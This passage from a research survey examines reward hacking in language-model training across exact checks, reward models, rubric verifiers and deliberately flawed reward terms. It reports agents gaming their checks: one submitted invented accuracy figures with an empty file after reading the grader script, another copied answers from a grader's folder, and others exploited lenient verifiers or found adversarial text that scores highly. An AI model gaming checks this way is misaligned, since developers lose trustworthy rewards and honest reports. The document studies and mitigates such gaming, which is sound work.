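However, the check covers only what it measures. A model that has to pass a set of tests can write code that returns the expected outputs for the tested inputs and fails on everything else, or it can edit the tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. The submission check required only a report with three numbers and a file for the classifier. The agent, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, read the checking script, noticed that it never opened the file, and submitted plausible numbers with an empty file. A readable rule helps the designer find loopholes, but here it also helped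 the agent find one.

A check can reject a good answer (a false negative), as when a program expects "0.5" and marks "one half" wrong, or accept a bad one (a false positive). False negatives can slow learning or push a model towards one way of writing its answers. Yu and colleagues worry more about false positives, because training can repeatedly reinforce the behaviour that received undeserved credit.

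They compared two ways of marking responses to questions about images. In the first, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct value, and an ordinary program compares the two. In the second, the language model judges the response directly. About 61 per cent of the criteria allowed an exact check, and the language model judged the rest under both methods. The table shows the percentage of criteria that received undeserved credit on 1,000 deliberately faulty responses.

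| Type of response | With exact checks | Model's judgement only |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| Irrelevant | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Written to fool the marker | 18.0 | 21.2 |

Exact checks reduced undeserved credit by 15 to 24 per cent. The two methods were almost equally accurate (95.0 and 95.3 per cent) on ordinary responses, so a developer who tested only on these would have had no reason to prefer exact checks. On responses written to fool the marker, criteria with an exact check still gave undeserved credit 21.4 per cent of the time, probably because a language model had to find the value for the program to compare.

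### Learned reward models

No program can check a piece of advice or an essay exactly, so developers often use a reward model, and training tends to exploit its estimation errors. The best-known experiment on this is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Its main result, as summarised in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), is that true reward falls predictably as training moves the policy away from its starting point.

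Later researchers disagree about what the experiment found on reward-model size. Zhang and colleagues write that the problem worsened with larger reward models and more training data. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, write that larger reward models delayed the decline without preventing it, which fits the account by Karwowski and colleagues.

In a small test by Tiwari and colleagues, the larger reward model was also harder to exploit. They searched for a sequence of 100 tokens, or short pieces of text, that would raise a reward model's score when added to flawed solutions to eight maths problems. The best sequence raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a version with 7 billion, the score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. If this holds more widely, a reward function that is complex in the sense of being larger can be harder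 to exploit.

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They give more frequent feedback than an exact check, and developers hope they reward sound reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether they do by training a small language model on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, with the process reward model's score as the only reward.

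One of the reward models estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and its score for the last step served as the reward. During training, this reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained model's solutions, 0.641 for the trained model's, and 0.472 for the reworded versions. Rewording therefore removed 43 per cent of the gain, a share they attribute to style. Since accuracy hardly improved, the other 57 per cent may come from content that merely resembles a good solution rather than from better reasoning.

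The other reward model looks for the first wrong step, and a solution's reward was its lowest step score, so adding a step could lower the reward but never raise it. The language model learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. Its reward reached the maximum of 1 within 100 training steps, and its accuracy fell to zero. Unlike CaRL, which applies its penalties to progress, this reward had no term for progress toward a solution.

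Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for gibberish that reward models score highly. One reward model that led a public ranking scored this gibberish higher than answers written by GPT-5. Random gibberish scored badly, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the high scores. Developers usually include a penalty in training for moving away from normal writing. The search had no such penalty, so ordinary training is less likely to produce this kind of gibberish.

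### Rubrics and the models that apply them

When a reward model goes wrong, a developer has no written term to inspect or correct. Rubrics are meant to solve this. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) list readable criteria and finer control among the advantages of rubrics. They also note that DeepSeek reports using rubrics to train its V4 model on tasks that are hard to verify.

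Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, with about 26 criteria on average in the sample they analysed. A verifier, which was itself a language model, judged whether a response met each criterion. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the verifier judges that the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

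$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

They ran the training once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one, keeping the questions and rubrics the same. Three more capable models formed a reference panel that played no part in training. Before training, the verifiers compared with the panel as follows, in percentages of all judgements:

| Verifier and subject | Agreed with panel | Credited wrongly | Rejected wrongly |
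|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Weak, science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Strong, science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation by comparing responses at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three members reject four, the exploitation rate is 40 per cent.

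Under the weak verifier, this rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise in medicine as the smaller model.

The exploitation rate can rise even if a model isn't learning to fool the verifier. Suppose a model leaves 1,000 criteria unmet, and at each checkpoint the verifier mistakenly credits a random 10 per cent of them. About 90 of these 100 will be newly credited each time, because the verifier rejected 90 per cent of the unmet criteria at the previous checkpoint. If the model also meets 140 new criteria, the rate is 90 out of 230, or 39 per cent. If progress later slows to 50 new criteria, the rate rises to 64 per cent.

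But slower progress alone can't explain the results. With constant random errors, the weak verifier's reward would have levelled off when real progress stopped. Instead, it kept rising until about the end of training, while the panel's score for the medical model peaked at 0.38 and slipped to 0.36. With the weak verifier, scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, they reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The model trained with the weak verifier still finished well above its starting point, so exploitation cancelled only part of what it had learned.

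Many of the exploited criteria had several parts. In 36 per cent of 53,447 cases, the verifier gave full credit to a response that met only some of a criterion's requirements, despite instructions to give credit only for meeting all of them. In 35 per cent, it treated something the response left unstated as stated. In most of the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

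One remedy for the first kind of error is to split compound criteria, which makes the rubric longer. Shan and Shao cite evidence that checklists of small yes-or-no items make automated judges more reliable. Suppose a criterion worth 2 points requires a response to name a drug and warn pregnant women not to take it. A lenient verifier may give both points to a response that only names the drug. If the criterion is split into two items worth 1 point each, the same response gets 1 point. Adding a term therefore reduces undeserved credit, contrary to what defenders of simple rewards would expect. The remaining point may still be undeserved, because naming the drug without the warning may be worse than saying nothing.

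Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to choose when to stop training without consulting the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing it. Across the four main runs, this measure had correlations of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 training steps of it. Unlike the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, this method doesn't require an upper limit on the proxy's error. But it uses answers that follow the rubric as its target, so developers can't use it to detect problems the rubric leaves out.

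### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect verifier would reward the wrong answers if the rubric were incomplete. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had three panel models compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong verifier. The panel chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when judging against the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4 per cent when judging overall quality without it. Of the 432 questions where neither comparison ended in a tie, 304 had the trained model winning with the rubric and the original winning without it.

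The judges without a rubric also rated several qualities on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded the model for including things. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those that require the absence of something, such as a false statement, carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

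Suppose a rubric gives 1 point for each of nine facts and 1 point for making no false statements. A short answer with four of the facts and no errors scores 5 out of 10. A long answer with eight of the facts and three false statements scores 8. The short answer would score higher only if the criterion against false statements were worth more than 4 points. Because that criterion is pass or fail, the second and third false statements don't lower the long answer's score any further.

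The theory of incomplete rewards predicts this kind of damage, since conciseness fell most and the rubrics did little to protect it. But some of the damage is a term error by the definition used so far, because the rubrics included accuracy but gave it too little weight.

The judgements without a rubric are not a neutral measure of quality, either. The judges had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, so a longer answer could lose marks even if the same proportion of its claims were true. Responses that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. A patient may still be worse off reading three false statements than one. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24,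 so the size of the loss depends heavily on the questions.

The experiment also roughly shows how much each kind of error matters. With the weak verifier, training lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong verifier and the same rubrics, the declines were 0.95 and 0.31. Errors in applying the rubric therefore accounted for at least 58 per cent of the decline in medicine and 81 per cent in science. Most of the remainder probably came from the rubrics themselves, although the strong verifier also made some errors.

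These estimates rest on one training run per setting and on models as judges. When marking individual criteria, the panel members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but no people compared whole answers. Repeating the training with more weight on absence criteria would show whether the balance of the rubric caused the decline, but nobody has done this yet.

### Adding a bad term on purpose

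Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of adding a single term to the reward. Their test environment, CHERRL, takes a rubric score from a language model and adds half a point if the response has a feature that doesn't improve its quality. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself and a fixed layout. Each training run added a bonus for one of them and kept everything else the same.

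The environment records the rubric score and the bonus separately, so a researcher can see when they diverge. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The table gives scores on separate tests after training on each subject. Dashes mark the two runs in which the model never learned to exploit the bonus.

| Training | Following instructions | Medical answers |
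|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Rubric and particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Rubric and self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Rubric and fixed layout | 27.3 | – |
| Rubric and blessings | – | 43.2 |

In all six runs with hacking, the model did worse than with the rubric alone, and in four it did worse than with no training. This is good evidence that one faulty term can undo the benefit of the others. But the bonus was large and the features were worthless by design, so the experiment provides little evidence about terms that measure something useful imperfectly.

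In the two exceptions, the rewarded feature was probably too rare for the model to find the bonus. Blessings, for instance, rarely occur in answers about following instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model might have found it with much more training.

In the other runs, the model began exploiting the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to start sooner when the feature was more common among good responses early in training. On the instruction-following task, for instance, particular words were slightly more common in good responses than in bad ones, and the model was exploiting them by step 116. Self-praise was much less common in good responses, and the model didn't start exploiting it until step 478. As the model learned to answer well, it also learned the features that accompanied good answers.

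If this pattern holds beyond these six runs, models may learn soonest to exploit the terms that correlate with what designers want, which are the terms designers usually choose, as *Correlated Proxies* assumes. Discovering an exploit is also different from being able to carry it out. When Wang and colleagues directly asked the untrained model for the fixed layout, it succeeded only 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features. Exploitation of the layout bonus also grew more slowly once it had begun.

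### A short rubric that helped

Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence here for adding terms to a reward. They trained a model to answer questions about images, first with a reward that checked only the outcome and then with a rubric. In a sample of the training questions, each rubric had about three criteria, covering features such as image details and reasoning steps. The table gives average scores on 15 tests for three sets of training questions. The untrained model scored 73.5.

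| Training questions | Outcome check | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are modest but appear with all three sets. On many of the tests, performance under the outcome check levelled off or declined during long training, while performance under the rubric held up for longer. The additional terms therefore seem to have made the reward more robust, at least over the experiment's 1,000 training steps.

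Yu and colleagues designed the reward to limit exploitation. They used exact checks wherever they could, withheld the correct values from the model that extracted values, and withheld the image from both the extractor and the judge. When they gave the judge the image, undeserved credit for responses with no final answer rose from 11.5 to 14.1 per cent, probably because the judge worked out the answer itself and credited the response with it.

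They also divided criteria into essential and additional ones. A response scores 0 if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Suppose the right answer is worth 0.5 and two supporting details are worth 0.25 each. In an ordinary sum, a wrong answer with both details scores 0.5, the same as a right answer with neither. If the right answer is essential, the wrong answer scores 0. The details can then distinguish between good responses, but a model can't get points for them without answering correctly. CaRL similarly prevents its extra terms from becoming independent sources of reward.

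The comparison has some weaknesses. Yu and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average on the tests themselves, which inflates the scores of both methods. The tests also mostly mark final answers, so they wouldn't show whether the rubric encouraged long or padded reasoning. And the model that applied the rubric had been specially trained to do so, after which it marked 95 per cent of criteria correctly. A developer who added the same terms but used a weak verifier could get a very different result.

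The medical rubrics were about eight times as long as these and lowered overall quality as rated by judges without a rubric. But the rubrics also differed in how they scored answers. The medical ones mostly rewarded added content and simply summed the points, while Yu and colleagues made the correct answer a condition for earning anything else. The comparison therefore doesn't show that three criteria are safer than 26.

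### When the honest task gets harder

Adding requirements to a reward function can also increase exploitation without adding loopholes, because it can make honest success harder. Suppose a model meets a single requirement honestly 80 per cent of the time, while a trick that fools the checker works 30 per cent of the time. Honest work then earns more reward on average. If the developer demands eight such requirements at once, and success on each is independent, honest work succeeds only 17 per cent of the time, so the trick earns more reward if it still works 30 per cent of the time.

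Thaman's benchmark gives some evidence of this effect. In it, 13 models attempted multi-step tasks, such as searching logs and processing data, in which they could take shortcuts. The models exploited these between 0 and 13.9 per cent of the time. Models that had almost never cheated did so more often on harder versions of the tasks. Thaman suggests that their training suppressed exploits only as long as they could still find an honest solution. All 13 models date from before 2026, so the point at which a task becomes too hard has probably changed since.

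DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from its base model, had the highest rate of cheating. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training, but its later training relied mainly on imitating examples, and it cheated only 0.6 per cent of the time. Because all of the later training differed between the two models, the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, much less to the length of any reward function.

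Difficulty also complicates other comparisons. The small model that Tiwari and colleagues trained could solve almost none of the competition problems, so it had little chance of raising its reward by reasoning correctly. A stronger model might have exploited the same reward models less. CHERRL avoids this problem because its bonus left the honest task unchanged. To test whether longer rewards are more exploitable in general, researchers would need to add useful terms while keeping honest success about as hard as before.

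Designers can also reduce exploitation without changing the reward. Thaman restricted what the agents could reach in their environment, which cut exploits by 88 per cent with no loss in task success. In one log-searching task, an agent had found a folder meant for the grader and copied the answers from it. When Thaman removed access to the folder, the same agent solved the task by searching the log.
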